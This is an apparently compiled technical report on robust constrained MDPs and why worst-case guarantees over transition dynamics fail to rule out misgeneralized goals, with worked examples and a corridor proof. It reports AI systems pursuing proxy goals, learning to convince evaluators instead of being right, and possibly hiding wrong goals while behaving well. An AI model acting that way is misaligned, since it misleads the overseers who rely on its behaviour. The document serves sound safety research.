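# Why robustness to uncertain dynamics does not protect against misgeneralized goals

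## What are robust constrained MDPs and misgeneralized goals?

A robust constrained Markov decision process is a mathematical model of decision-making in which an agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping a specified cost within a limit. It must do both under every model of its environment in a given set. Much of the interest in this framework comes from robotics and similar fields, where systems learn in a simulator that only approximates the world they will work in. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained on correct rewards keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. The two ideas come from separate literatures, but both concern what happens when an agent leaves the conditions it trained in.

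### A delivery robot on a slippery floor

A robot carries parcels through an office building. At each moment the building is in some state, which includes the robot's position, its speed and whether it holds a parcel. The robot takes an action, such as turning or braking, and a new state follows, partly by chance. Braking nearly always stops the robot on a dry floor, but on a wet floor it may slide another metre. The transition kernel, written P and also called the dynamics, gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. After each step the robot receives a reward, a number that the designers assign to what just happened, such as ten points for delivering a parcel to its addressee and a small deduction for every second on the way.

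A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of states, actions, rewards, a kernel, and the odds of starting in each state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action settle the odds of the next state, whatever came before. A policy, written π, is the rule the robot uses to choose actions from what it has observed. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), a set of lecture notes, defines policies broadly enough to draw on the whole history, so a robot that skidded an hour ago may drive more slowly now. The usual measure of a policy is its expected return, which is the total reward it collects over time, averaged over chance, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones.

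Designers usually care about more than reward, so a constrained MDP adds a cost and requires the policy to keep its expected total within a budget. In an example from *SPiDR* (2025), a paper on moving policies from simulators to real robots, the reward encourages reaching a goal and the cost counts collisions with obstacles. Because the expected total is an average, it can stay within budget even if the cost is very high at some moment. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes the standard formulation for this reason and instead limits the highest cost along the way.

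All of this assumes that the designers know the kernel. Suppose the robot can reach its destination by a polished corridor in two minutes or by a carpeted loop in three, and cannot tell beforehand whether someone has just mopped the corridor. The corridor leads to an average of 0.01 collisions per trip when dry and 0.20 after mopping, while the carpet always leads to an average of 0.02. The budget is 0.05. A designer who works only from the dry-floor kernel will choose the corridor, because both routes are within budget and the corridor is faster. The first time the robot takes the corridor after mopping, the expected number of collisions will be four times the budget.

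To avoid relying on a single kernel, the designer defines an uncertainty set 𝒫, which contains every kernel that seems plausible, and judges each policy by its performance under the worst of them. With both the dry and the mopped floor in the set, the corridor is ruled out because its worst case, 0.20, is over budget. The robot takes the carpet instead, which takes a minute longer but stays within budget on either floor. Grand-Clément describes this as a game in which the designer first picks a policy, and then an adversary, often called "Nature", picks the kernel in 𝒫 that is worst for that policy.

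Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, combine the constraint budget with the set of kernels, and a main motive is the move from simulation to reality. They estimate transition probabilities from data, and their uncertainty set contains every kernel within a certain distance of the estimate. The distance shrinks as more transitions are recorded, so the set is small for a well-explored corridor and large for a rarely visited basement. Their model takes the worst case separately for performance and for the constraint cost, and the kernel that is worst for delivery times need not be the one that is worst for collisions. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) addresses the same risk that a policy may satisfy its constraints in simulation and violate them in reality.

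### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Suppose that in every simulated morning of the robot's training, the addressee sits at the east end of the building. The reward is correct, since the robot earns its ten points only when the right person gets the parcel. But "find the addressee" and "go to the east end" earn the same points in training, so the reward does not favour either rule. If the addressee then moves to the west wing, a robot that has learned the east-end rule will still corner neatly, brake early on wet patches and steer around people, but it will go to the addressee's old desk, which is now empty.

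The intended objective here is to find the addressee. This is the reward function that the designers train on and want the agent to pursue. Going to the east end is a proxy goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a proxy goal as a reward function whose optimal behaviour is similar to that of the intended objective in most training situations but radically different in some new ones.

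*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the failure. An agent trained on a reward R enters an environment that differs from its training environment. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent now earns little reward because it continues to act capably but appears to optimize a different reward, R′. This requires training varied enough to teach skills that survive the change, and a proxy that correlates with the intended objective during training but not afterwards. Langosco and colleagues call both conditions weak, since nearly every real task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. The conditions do not guarantee the failure, though. Which goal an agent ends up with depends largely on what is easier for its network and training algorithm to learn, and a proxy can be easier because it relies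 on simpler features or provides reward more often.

An agent can also do badly in a new environment because it has become incompetent. If the robot's camera is mounted upside down, for example, the robot will probably get stuck against a wall. Langosco and colleagues call this a failure of capability generalization. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) showed both this failure and goal misgeneralization in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. When they flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it skillfully avoided every obstacle but kept following the partner as its penalties accumulated.

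Low reward alone cannot separate the two cases, so Langosco and colleagues propose a test that compares two explanations of the path a policy takes in the new environment. The path may come from an agent, which optimizes some reward function from a list of candidates, or from what they call a device, which follows a fixed rule and optimizes nothing. They tried the test on a small grid where a policy had to reach a goal square. The probability of "agent" was 0.9999 for a policy that reliably walked to the goal's old location and about 0.07 for one that had memorized a single route and moved at random elsewhere. They concede that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments and that a sensible list of candidate goals is hard to write down.

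Shah and colleagues define the failure for any learning system, not only reinforcement learning, and require that the system still be able to do the intended task in the new setting, at least after a little tuning. Suppose the west wing is behind a door that the robot cannot open, and the robot drives to the east end anyway. This can count as goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, because the robot acts in a goal-directed way and earns little reward. Shah and colleagues' definition makes it a capability failure, because the robot could not have delivered the parcel whatever its goal. Their stricter definition is more useful here because it isolates failures caused by the wrong goal.

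### What "goal" means here

A parcel robot can have a goal under either definition. Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing some task well, and they say the system need not represent the goal internally or desire it. A goal in this sense is a description that is useful because it predicts what the agent will do in situations nobody has yet observed. "It goes to the east end" is a good description of the robot if it lets the designers predict where the robot will stop on the day the addressee moves.

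Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, use the example of a bear, which hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps a biologist guess what bears will do as the climate changes, whatever goes on in the bear's head. Their main results concern the limits of such guesses. They consider a medical AI that chooses treatments to maximize an outcome and has learned the effect of each treatment exactly. It is then used on patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models of the world that fit everything observed so far but imply opposite treatments for these patients. An observer who knows what the system is maximizing therefore still cannot predict its choice. In other cases, past behaviour does rule out some decisions.

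Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their reasons is granularity. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and its run looks the same in each case. The first part of the criticism matters little here, because the argument needs only a model that fits well enough to predict where the robot will stop. Granularity is a real difficulty, however, because "go to the east end" and "go to the desk by the big window" fit the robot's record equally well until somebody moves the desk. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity in their own agents, but consider it enough to show that some plausible proxy explains the behaviour.

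The description also leaves open how the agent works internally, which can be complicated. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese always lay near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network went for the cheese in some mazes and for the corner in others. Across about 5,000 mazes, three measures of distance predicted which it would go for with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The researchers also found eleven channels that tracked the position of the cheese, and they could often send the agent to a different spot by changing just one of 32,768 activations. So "it wants the corner" was too simple even as a description of behaviour, and the network still carried the information it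 would have needed to do the intended task.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found something similar in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model navigating text versions of grid mazes. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. They argue for probing a model's internals alongside its behaviour, partly because consistent failure may reflect weak capabilities and a system with the wrong internal goals could behave well for as long as that served those goals.

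### Three places where error can sit

When a robot fails, its designer can look for the fault in three places. The first is the model of the environment. For example, the kernel might model a dry floor when the floor is wet. The second is the written reward and cost. The reward might count a parcel as delivered wherever the robot puts it down, or the cost might count collisions with people but not with glass doors. This is specification error, a reward or cost function that fails to express what the designers want. The third is the goal that the trained policy pursues, which can be wrong even when the kernel is accurate and the reward and cost are correct.

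Shah and colleagues distinguish specification error from goal misgeneralization using three objectives: the ideal objective designers have in mind, the design objective they use to build the system, and the objective revealed by the system's behaviour. Specification error is a gap between the ideal and design objectives, and goal misgeneralization is a gap between the design and revealed objectives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates them in much the same way. Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often.

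Langosco and colleagues point out that the agent's score on the written reward gives a practical way to tell a specification error from a misgeneralized goal. After a specification error, the agent does something unwanted but still scores highly, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward that trained it. The robot that drops parcels in the lobby collects its ten points each time, and the robot at the empty desk collects nothing.

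Real failures can be hard to classify. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which still gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned from harmless questions to be informative and then done the same with harmful ones, which would make this a misgeneralized goal. But OpenAI had told its human raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have rewarded answers like this, in which case the feedback was at fault. Shah and colleagues leave the case undecided. A system can also have more than one kind of error. For example, a robot with a poor model of the floor can also be heading to the wrong desk.

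Robust constrained MDPs address error in the transition kernel by considering a set of possible kernels and preparing for the worst one. Grand-Clément's notes deal mostly with uncertain transitions and known rewards, and Russel and colleagues work with one given performance measure, one given constraint cost and one budget. Neither formulation has a term for the goal that a trained policy ends up pursuing.

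## What does a robust constraint guarantee promise?

Written out in full, a robust constrained MDP is the problem of finding the policy π that achieves the following:

maximize: min over P ∈ 𝒫 of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to: max over P ∈ 𝒫 of E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, and d is the budget. E[…] is the average over random outcomes when the agent follows π and the environment follows P. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later steps count less. The first line uses the kernel that is worst for return, and the second uses the kernel that is worst for cost, which may be different.

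A policy that satisfies the constraint is feasible. As Wang, Miao and Zou (2022) explain in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, every feasible policy keeps to its constraint under every kernel in the set 𝒫. The best feasible policy is also guaranteed to earn at least its worst-case return under each of those kernels. The designers do not need to know which kernel is the true one, but 𝒫 must contain it, so a lot depends on how they construct that set.

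### Building the set from data

Designers rarely have a list of possible kernels as simple as "dry" and "mopped". They usually have a log of transitions, which they can use to estimate how likely each next state is after each action. Russel and colleagues measure how far other distributions are from this estimate using the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences in probability over all next states. If one distribution gives success and failure probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and another gives 0.90 and 0.10, the L1 distance between them is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. The largest possible distance is 2, for two distributions with no outcome in common.

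For each state and action, the set contains every distribution within this radius of the estimate:

radius = √((2/n) · log(S·A·2^S / δ))

Here n is the number of logged transitions from that state and action, S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and log is the natural logarithm. δ is the probability the designer will accept that the set misses the true kernel. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of n independent samples is likely to differ from the true mean.

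In a problem with five states, two actions and δ = 0.05, S·A·2^S is 320. Dividing by 0.05 gives 6,400, whose logarithm is about 8.76. With 100 transitions for a given state and action, the radius is about 0.42. With five transitions it is about 1.87, which is close to useless because a set of radius 2 contains every distribution. Nature can move up to half the radius in probability from one outcome to another, which is about 0.21 with 100 transitions and more than 0.9 with five.

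The radius shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. Reducing it to 0.1 in this small problem takes about 1,750 transitions for each of the ten state-action pairs. Larger problems need more transitions per pair because the 2^S inside the logarithm makes the squared radius grow roughly in proportion to the number of states. With 100 states and ten actions, 100 transitions per pair give a radius of about 1.26. Russel and colleagues note that their method also works with other kinds of set, and a designer who knows something about the physics can often justify a much smaller set.

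The choice of δ has less effect on the radius. In their test, Russel and colleagues used 100 samples per pair and set δ to 0.9. Taken literally, this lets the set miss the true kernel nine times in ten, though they may have meant 90% confidence, which would be δ = 0.1. In the five-state problem, the two readings give radii of 0.34 and 0.40. The difference matters more for what the designer can conclude. In an exercise, Grand-Clément asks readers to show that a robust policy achieves its worst-case return with at least the probability that the set contains the true kernel. The same reasoning applies to cost, so with δ = 0.05 the policy stays within budget with probability at least 95% over the random draw of the data.

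### Checking a policy against its budget

Suppose the delivery robot makes one tight turn per trip. A failed turn has a cost of 1, a successful one has a cost of 0, and the budget is 0.08. The designer estimates from the robot's log that the turn fails with probability 0.05, so the expected cost is 0.05, which is within budget.

Now suppose the L1 radius is 0.1. Up to 0.05 of probability can shift from success to failure, because the L1 distance counts both the decrease in success and the increase in failure. The worst-case failure probability is therefore 0.10, which is over budget, so a policy that passes under the estimated kernel fails the robust check.

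The designer can look for a gentler turn or collect more data. If the estimate stays at 0.05, the turn will pass once the radius falls to 0.06. With the five-state formula, this takes about 4,900 transitions instead of 1,750. The true failure rate may be 0.05, in which case the robust check has rejected an acceptable turn. Designers accept some mistakes of this kind to avoid approving a turn that fails too often.

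### Letting Nature choose separately in every state

A policy usually passes through many states, so the worst case also depends on whether Nature's choices in different states are linked. Most work on these problems assumes they are not. In the strictest version, Nature picks the next-state probabilities separately for each state-action pair, and every combination of permitted picks belongs to 𝒫. Such a set is called rectangular, because in a rectangle any permitted width can go with any permitted height. Grand-Clément also covers a looser version in which choices are separate across states but may be linked across actions in the same state.

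This can make the computed worst case much worse than anything that could happen. Suppose the robot's route crosses two corridors, each adding 0.01 expected collisions when dry and 0.20 after mopping. The building's only cleaner mops at most one of them a day, so the real worst case is 0.21 expected collisions. A rectangular set cannot express "at most one", so it includes a day when both corridors are wet, with 0.40 expected collisions. A designer with a budget of 0.30 would therefore reject the route, even though it always stays within that budget.

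Researchers accept this pessimism because it makes the problem much easier to solve. Grand-Clément shows that for a general set, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm is efficient on every large instance. The proof shows that an efficient algorithm for this could also be used to decide efficiently whether a network has a route that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start, a problem known to be hard. When the set is rectangular, finding the worst case means solving an ordinary MDP with Nature as the agent. Nature's actions in each state are the transition probabilities it may choose there, and its reward is the original agent's reward with the sign reversed. Standard algorithms can solve this MDP, and each round of the simplest one multiplies the remaining error by at most γ.

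### Why the best feasible policy is hard to find

Even with a rectangular set, combining robustness with a constraint causes problems that neither causes alone. Solvers for ordinary constrained MDPs usually maximize return minus a weight λ times the amount by which cost exceeds its limit. They raise λ when the policy's cost is above the limit and lower it when the cost is below. Under mild conditions, the right λ gives the same best value as the original problem, a property called strong duality.

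With a single kernel, the method works partly because return minus λ times cost is the return for a modified reward, r − λc. With a set of kernels, the worst kernel for return and the worst for cost may differ, so the two can no longer be combined this way. The standard proof of strong duality also fails, because it needs every blend of two policies' state-action frequencies to be achievable by some policy. Wang and colleagues gave an example where this is false once each policy faces its own worst kernel. That left open whether strong duality could still hold. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that it can fail, using a two-state example, in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*.

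In their example, the agent starts in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. It can stay there or try to leave. An attempt to leave fails with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. If it succeeds, the agent spends one step in a second state, which gives no reward, and then returns. The constraint requires a minimum amount of discounted time in the second state. Frequent successes lower the return, while frequent failures make the constraint harder to meet. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a required minimum of 0.1, Ma and colleagues' formulas give a best achievable worst-case return of about 1.727. The pricing method gives about 1.755, which no policy of the kind they consider can achieve.

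Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, had already closed such gaps by letting the agent pick one of several policies at random at the start of each episode and follow it throughout. Strong duality then holds again, provided that some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin. In the two-state example, the agent could always try to leave in 45% of episodes and always stay in the other 55%. This meets the required minimum of 0.1 on average and earns 1.755. However, the agent never visits the second state in more than half of episodes, so a designer who wants every policy the agent may draw to satisfy the constraint should not accept this solution.

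The duality gap affects the search for the best policy but not the validity of the guarantee, because a feasible policy is feasible however the designer found it. Ma and colleagues' algorithm does not use Lagrange multipliers. If the policy violates a constraint by more than a set tolerance, the algorithm improves the policy on that constraint. Otherwise it improves the return, and it keeps a record of the best feasible policy so far. But the tolerance in their proof includes a term that grows with the size of the uncertainty set, so the proof allows larger violations when the designer is more uncertain about the environment. They added this term after an online discussion of the paper exposed an error in an earlier version.

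Another problem is that an optimal policy for a robust constrained MDP may need memory, even with a rectangular set. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* shows this with an example. An ordinary constrained MDP has an optimal policy that looks only at the current state, and so does a robust MDP with a rectangular set and no constraint. The paper's example amounts to a game in which the agent first receives either one point of reward or one point of safety, with roughly equal odds, and then chooses one more point of either kind. It tries to maximize reward but must finish with at least one point of safety on average.

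An agent that remembers its first point can choose the other kind and finish with one of each, whatever the odds. An agent without memory must decide in advance how often to choose safety. Suppose the odds could differ from one half by up to x. Safety might come first with probability only 1/2 − x, so the agent must choose safety with probability at least 1/2 + x. If instead reward comes first with probability only 1/2 − x, the agent's expected reward is at most (1/2 − x) + (1/2 − x), or 1 − 2x. When x is 0.1, this is 0.8, compared with 1 for the agent that remembers. The difference disappears when x is zero, which is why ordinary constrained MDPs do not have this problem.

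The remedy is to add the remaining budget to the state, so that the agent always knows how much it must still save or may still use. The paper proves that an optimal policy needs no other memory. It also shows how many simulated transitions are enough to learn, with high probability, a policy whose return and constraint are both within ε of their targets. For one common kind of set, this number grows roughly as S·A·H⁵/ε², where H is the number of steps in an episode, so doubling the length of an episode multiplies it by about 32. With several constraints, the number of states to compute grows exponentially with the number of budgets. Some researchers do without memory. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (Varagapriya, 2025) considers only policies that depend on the current state, and accepts some loss of performance in exchange for a problem that is easier to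 handle.

### An experiment with altered bodies

Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, tested whether robust training helps agents keep to their constraints when the dynamics change. They used six tasks in a physics simulator, such as swinging up a pole on a cart or making a two-legged figure walk. Each task had a limit on some quantity, such as the speed of the joints.

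During training, the agent always acted in the standard version of the simulator. At each step, the simulator also computed where the same action would have led in three altered versions, for example ones with poles of different lengths. The learning algorithm then used the worst outcome for return and, separately, the worst outcome for cost. Afterwards, the researchers tested the agents on nine or ten altered versions not used in training.

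The table shows averages over all tasks and test versions for two standard learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO. Overshoot is how far an agent's average cost exceeded its limit, or zero if the agent stayed within it. The highest possible return was 1,000.

| Training method | Overshoot, D4PG | Overshoot, DMPO | Return, D4PG | Return, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constraint | 0.18 | 0.19 | 673 | 599 |
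| Robust return only | 0.17 | 0.19 | 708 | 686 |
| Robust constraint only | 0.11 | 0.12 | 684 | 674 |
| Robust return and constraint | 0.10 | 0.10 | 734 | 752 |

Robust training reduced the overshoot by almost half and increased return. Preparing for the worst case in return alone barely changed the overshoot, so the improvement came from preparing for the worst case in cost. The clearest example was the walking figure with altered thighs. All four versions of DMPO learned to respect the speed limit on the standard body, but only the two with a robust constraint still respected it on an altered body. The robust agents stayed well below the limit, and Mankowitz and colleagues suggest they may have been too cautious.

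An average overshoot of 0.10 is still large, since the limit itself was 0.1 or 0.115 in the four tasks that the paper describes in detail. But the theoretical guarantee did not cover the test versions, which were not among the three in the uncertainty set, and training was not guaranteed to find a feasible policy. Wang and colleagues point out that this method, like the earlier one by Russel and colleagues, finds a policy's worst-case value and then improves the policy with a standard technique. This ignores that the worst kernel can change when the policy does, so an update may not improve the policy. The results are good evidence that robust training helps in practice, but they do not show agents achieving the full guarantee.

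Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small grid world where the ground could become slippery. Their robust algorithm learned a longer path that stayed within the cost limit of 0.2 even in the worst case, while an ordinary constrained algorithm learned the shortest path. They also trained a simulated car to climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit. When they raised gravity from 0.0025 to 0.003 in the simulator's units, the robust version broke the limit much less.

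### What the guarantee takes as given

The guarantee applies to a real robot only if the true kernel lies in 𝒫. Hoeffding's inequality accounts only for sampling error and assumes the logged transitions came from the kernel the robot will face. If all the logged data comes from the summer and the entrance ices over in January, collecting more summer data will only shrink the set around the wrong kernel. Often there is no such bound, and Mankowitz and colleagues note that practitioners commonly choose the set by hand, using what they know about the system. The guarantee then depends on how well they judge what could change.

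The model must also include every relevant state and action. If the robot cannot see whether the floor is wet, the same observation may be followed by a safe stop on one day and a slide on another. A designer can let the policy use recent observations in place of the true state, but a policy that is within budget in this simplified model may be over budget in reality. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) shows that lowering the budget by a certain margin solves this problem, and that the margin needed shrinks as the policy uses more of its history. Missing actions are harder to allow for, because if the robot can call the lift but the model has no such action, none of the kernels in 𝒫 describes what happens next.

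The guarantee covers only the policy that the designers evaluated, because the constraint is an inequality about one particular π. If engineers retrain the network after the check, or compress it to fit the robot's processor, they have a new policy that needs its own check. The evaluation is also usually an estimate. Ma and colleagues' proof, for example, assumes that the estimated worst-case values are within a fixed error of the true ones.

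The budget applies to an average, so individual runs can go far over it. A budget of 0.05 collisions per trip allows one trip in a thousand to have 50 collisions if the others have none. Discounting weakens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start. Designers who care about single runs can instead require the total to stay within bounds with high probability. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* explains how to adapt its method for this. Even then, some runs may break the limit. Limits that hold for every policy need a different approach, such as blocking dangerous actions as they arise.

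Finally, the reward and the cost must be correct. Zhang and colleagues assume both are known, as does Varagapriya. Other researchers have studied uncertain rewards, but that requires a different uncertainty set. A robot whose cost function leaves out glass doors can break one on every trip and still stay within budget under every kernel in 𝒫. Similarly, the guaranteed return is a minimum amount of r, even if r measures the wrong thing.

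## Can a worst case over transitions tell the intended goal from a proxy?

A worst case over transitions can distinguish an intended goal from a proxy only if some transition kernel in the uncertainty set leads to a situation where the two goals require different actions. If no kernel does, a policy that pursues the proxy has the same worst-case return and worst-case cost as the intended policy, so the robust problem does not favor either. The proof of this and the corridor example that follows, including its numbers, were worked out for this report from standard definitions, not taken from a published paper.

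### Why identical behaviour gets identical scores

A history is the sequence of states the agent has visited and actions it has taken up to some moment. A history is reachable if at least one kernel in 𝒫 gives it positive probability under the policy in question. Suppose two policies, π and π′, choose actions with the same probabilities after every reachable history.

Under any one kernel P from the set, both policies have the same probability of starting in each state, because the environment determines the starting state. Suppose a history is equally likely under both policies. If its probability is zero, every longer history that begins with it also has probability zero. If its probability is positive, the history is reachable, so both policies choose the next action with the same probabilities, and P then gives the same probabilities for the next state. Every history that extends it by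 one step is therefore also equally likely under both policies, and repeating the argument covers histories of any length. A policy and a kernel together determine the probabilities of complete trajectories, as Grand-Clément explains, so π and π′ produce the same distribution of trajectories under P.

Return and cost are averages over trajectories, so the two policies have the same return and the same cost under P. Since P could be any kernel in 𝒫, they also have the same lowest return and the same highest cost over the set. Their regret is the same too, because regret is the shortfall from the best return any policy could achieve under the same kernel, and that best return does not depend on which of the two policies the agent follows. Limiting the peak cost or the probability of going over budget would not help either, because both depend only on the distribution of trajectories.

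The result holds approximately when the policies rarely differ. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that, under every kernel in 𝒫, the agent has a probability of at most ε of reaching a history on which the policies differ. Their returns then differ by at most ε under each kernel, and so do their worst-case returns. For example, if a proxy changes the agent's behavior in at most one in a thousand episodes under every kernel, it can lower the worst-case return by at most 0.001.

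### A corridor with a coin

In a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, the agent starts in cell 2 and the coin is in cell 4. At each step the agent tries to move one cell left or right, but with probability p it stays where it is. The designers know only that p is between 0 and 0.3. Reaching the coin after k steps earns a reward of 0.9^k, and an episode ends when the agent reaches the coin or either end of the corridor.

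One policy, "go right", always moves right. Another, "go to the coin", checks where the coin is and moves towards it. With the coin in cell 4, both need two successful moves to the right. Let x be the average discount for one successful move. The first attempt multiplies the reward by 0.9, after which the agent has either succeeded or is back where it began, so:

x = 0.9 · [(1 − p) + p·x], which gives x = 0.9(1 − p) / (1 − 0.9p)

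Both policies have value x², which is 0.81 when moves never fail and falls as p rises, to 0.863² ≈ 0.745 at p = 0.3. The worst-case value of both is therefore 0.745. Letting p differ from cell to cell, which makes the set rectangular, does not change this value, because the worst choice is 0.3 in every cell.

Adding a constraint does not help. Suppose each attempted move uses one unit of battery, and later units are discounted in the same way as rewards. In the worst case, each policy's discounted battery use is (1 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.9), or about 2.55 units, so a limit of 3 allows both.

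When the coin is in cell 0, "Go to the coin" moves left instead of right and still has a worst-case value of 0.745. "Go right" walks to the empty end of the corridor and scores 0. Its battery use is still at most 2.55, so it stays within budget even though it does nothing the designers wanted.

The example simplifies an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end. They compare this to a known difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, where the aim is to infer a reward function from observed behaviour but several often fit. In CoinRun the designers knew the reward, but several goals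 fitted the agent's training experience.

Even the small corridor leaves many policies tied. A policy that moves left or right based on the agent's cell and the coin's cell must specify a move for each of the 12 combinations in which the episode is still running. When the coin is in cell 4, only the moves for the agent in cells 2 and 3 affect its behaviour. The other ten moves are free, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies share the worst-case value of 0.745. Only 64 of these go straight from cell 2 to the coin wherever it is. Training does not pick a policy at random, so 64/1,024 is not the probability of getting the right one, but the worst-case score does not help choose among the tied policies.

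### Whether a moved coin counts as a transition

So far, no transition model in 𝒫 can move the coin. Whether a larger set could include one that does depends on what the designers include in the state.

Suppose the state is only the agent's cell. The coin's location then appears only in the reward function, which gives a reward at cell 4. Moving the coin changes the reward function but not the transition probabilities, so no set of transition kernels over these five states can represent the change, even the set of all such kernels. A set of reward functions could represent it, but that is uncertainty about the reward, not the transitions. In this model, "go right" and "go to the coin" are the same policy, because both move right in cells 1, 2 and 3.

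If the state also records the coin's position, the two policies are different functions of the state, but they behave identically as long as the coin always starts in cell 4 and no kernel moves it. The designers can add a setup step before the agent's first move, in which the environment places the coin. Placing the coin is then a transition, and 𝒫 can contain kernels that place it differently. Suppose some of them put it in cell 0 with probability 0.05, and the setup step is not discounted. "Go right" then has a worst-case value of 0.95 × 0.745, or about 0.708, while "go to the coin" stays at 0.745, so the worst case over transitions now distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy.

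The formal framework of Abdel Sadek and colleagues allows this kind of variation. They call each concrete version of an environment a level, and levels can differ in both their starting state and their transition probabilities. In a level that does not distinguish the goals, such as the corridor with the coin in cell 4, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended objective, so training there gives no signal against pursuing the proxy. In a distinguishing level, such as the corridor with the coin in cell 0, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the intended objective by more than a chosen amount. A family of levels is thus much like an uncertainty set, and it can separate the goals if it includes distinguishing levels.

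### Which uncertainty sets add new states

An uncertainty set centred on one kernel, such as an estimate from data, is called a ball, and the kernel at its centre is the nominal kernel. If the nominal kernel always places the coin in cell 4, the distance used to define the ball determines whether it contains any kernel that can place the coin elsewhere.

A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If q is the nominal probability of an outcome and p is its probability under an alternative kernel, the KL divergence is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all outcomes. The sum is infinite if any outcome has q = 0 and p > 0. As the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) explains, every distribution within a finite KL radius must therefore give zero probability to any outcome that has zero probability under the nominal distribution. In the setup step, the nominal kernel allows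 only one placement, so a KL ball of any finite radius contains only that placement.

Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) show in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* that Nature can put all the probability on the worst next state once the radius reaches log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest positive probability in the nominal kernel. But Nature can choose only among next states that already had a positive probability under that kernel. A larger radius therefore makes the set more pessimistic about those states without adding new ones.

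A KL set cannot create a difference between "go right" and "go to the coin", but it can magnify one that appears under the nominal kernel. Suppose the nominal kernel places the coin in cell 0 in 1% of episodes. On average, "go right" then scores less than 0.01 below "go to the coin". A KL radius of 0.1 lets Nature raise the 1% to about 8%, which lowers the worst-case value of "go right" to about 0.685. At a radius of log 100, or about 4.6, Nature can put the coin in cell 0 every time, and the worst-case value falls to 0.

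Under the L1 distance, an outcome with q = 0 contributes only p, so an L1 ball can include placements that the nominal kernel never produces, up to a total probability of half the radius. Love and Bayraksan's *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs* gives a general rule for distances of this kind, which sum q·φ(p/q) over outcomes for some convex function φ. When q = 0, the outcome contributes p times the limit of φ(t)/t as t grows. If that limit is finite, an outcome with zero nominal probability can "pop", meaning that it receives positive probability in the worst case. The limit is 1 for the L1 distance, where φ(t) is |t − 1|, and infinite for the KL divergence, where φ(t) is t·log t − t + 1.

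The worst-case values below come from applying these definitions to the setup step. The nominal kernel always puts the coin in cell 4, only the coin's position can vary, and p is still between 0 and 0.3.

| Set around the nominal placement | Highest probability of a coin in cell 0 | "Go right" | "Go to the coin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL ball, any radius | 0 | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| L1 ball, radius 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.708 | 0.745 |
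| L1 ball, radius 0.1, no new outcomes allowed | 0 | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| Contamination, share 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.708 | 0.745 |
| Reverse KL ball, radius 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.674 | 0.745 |

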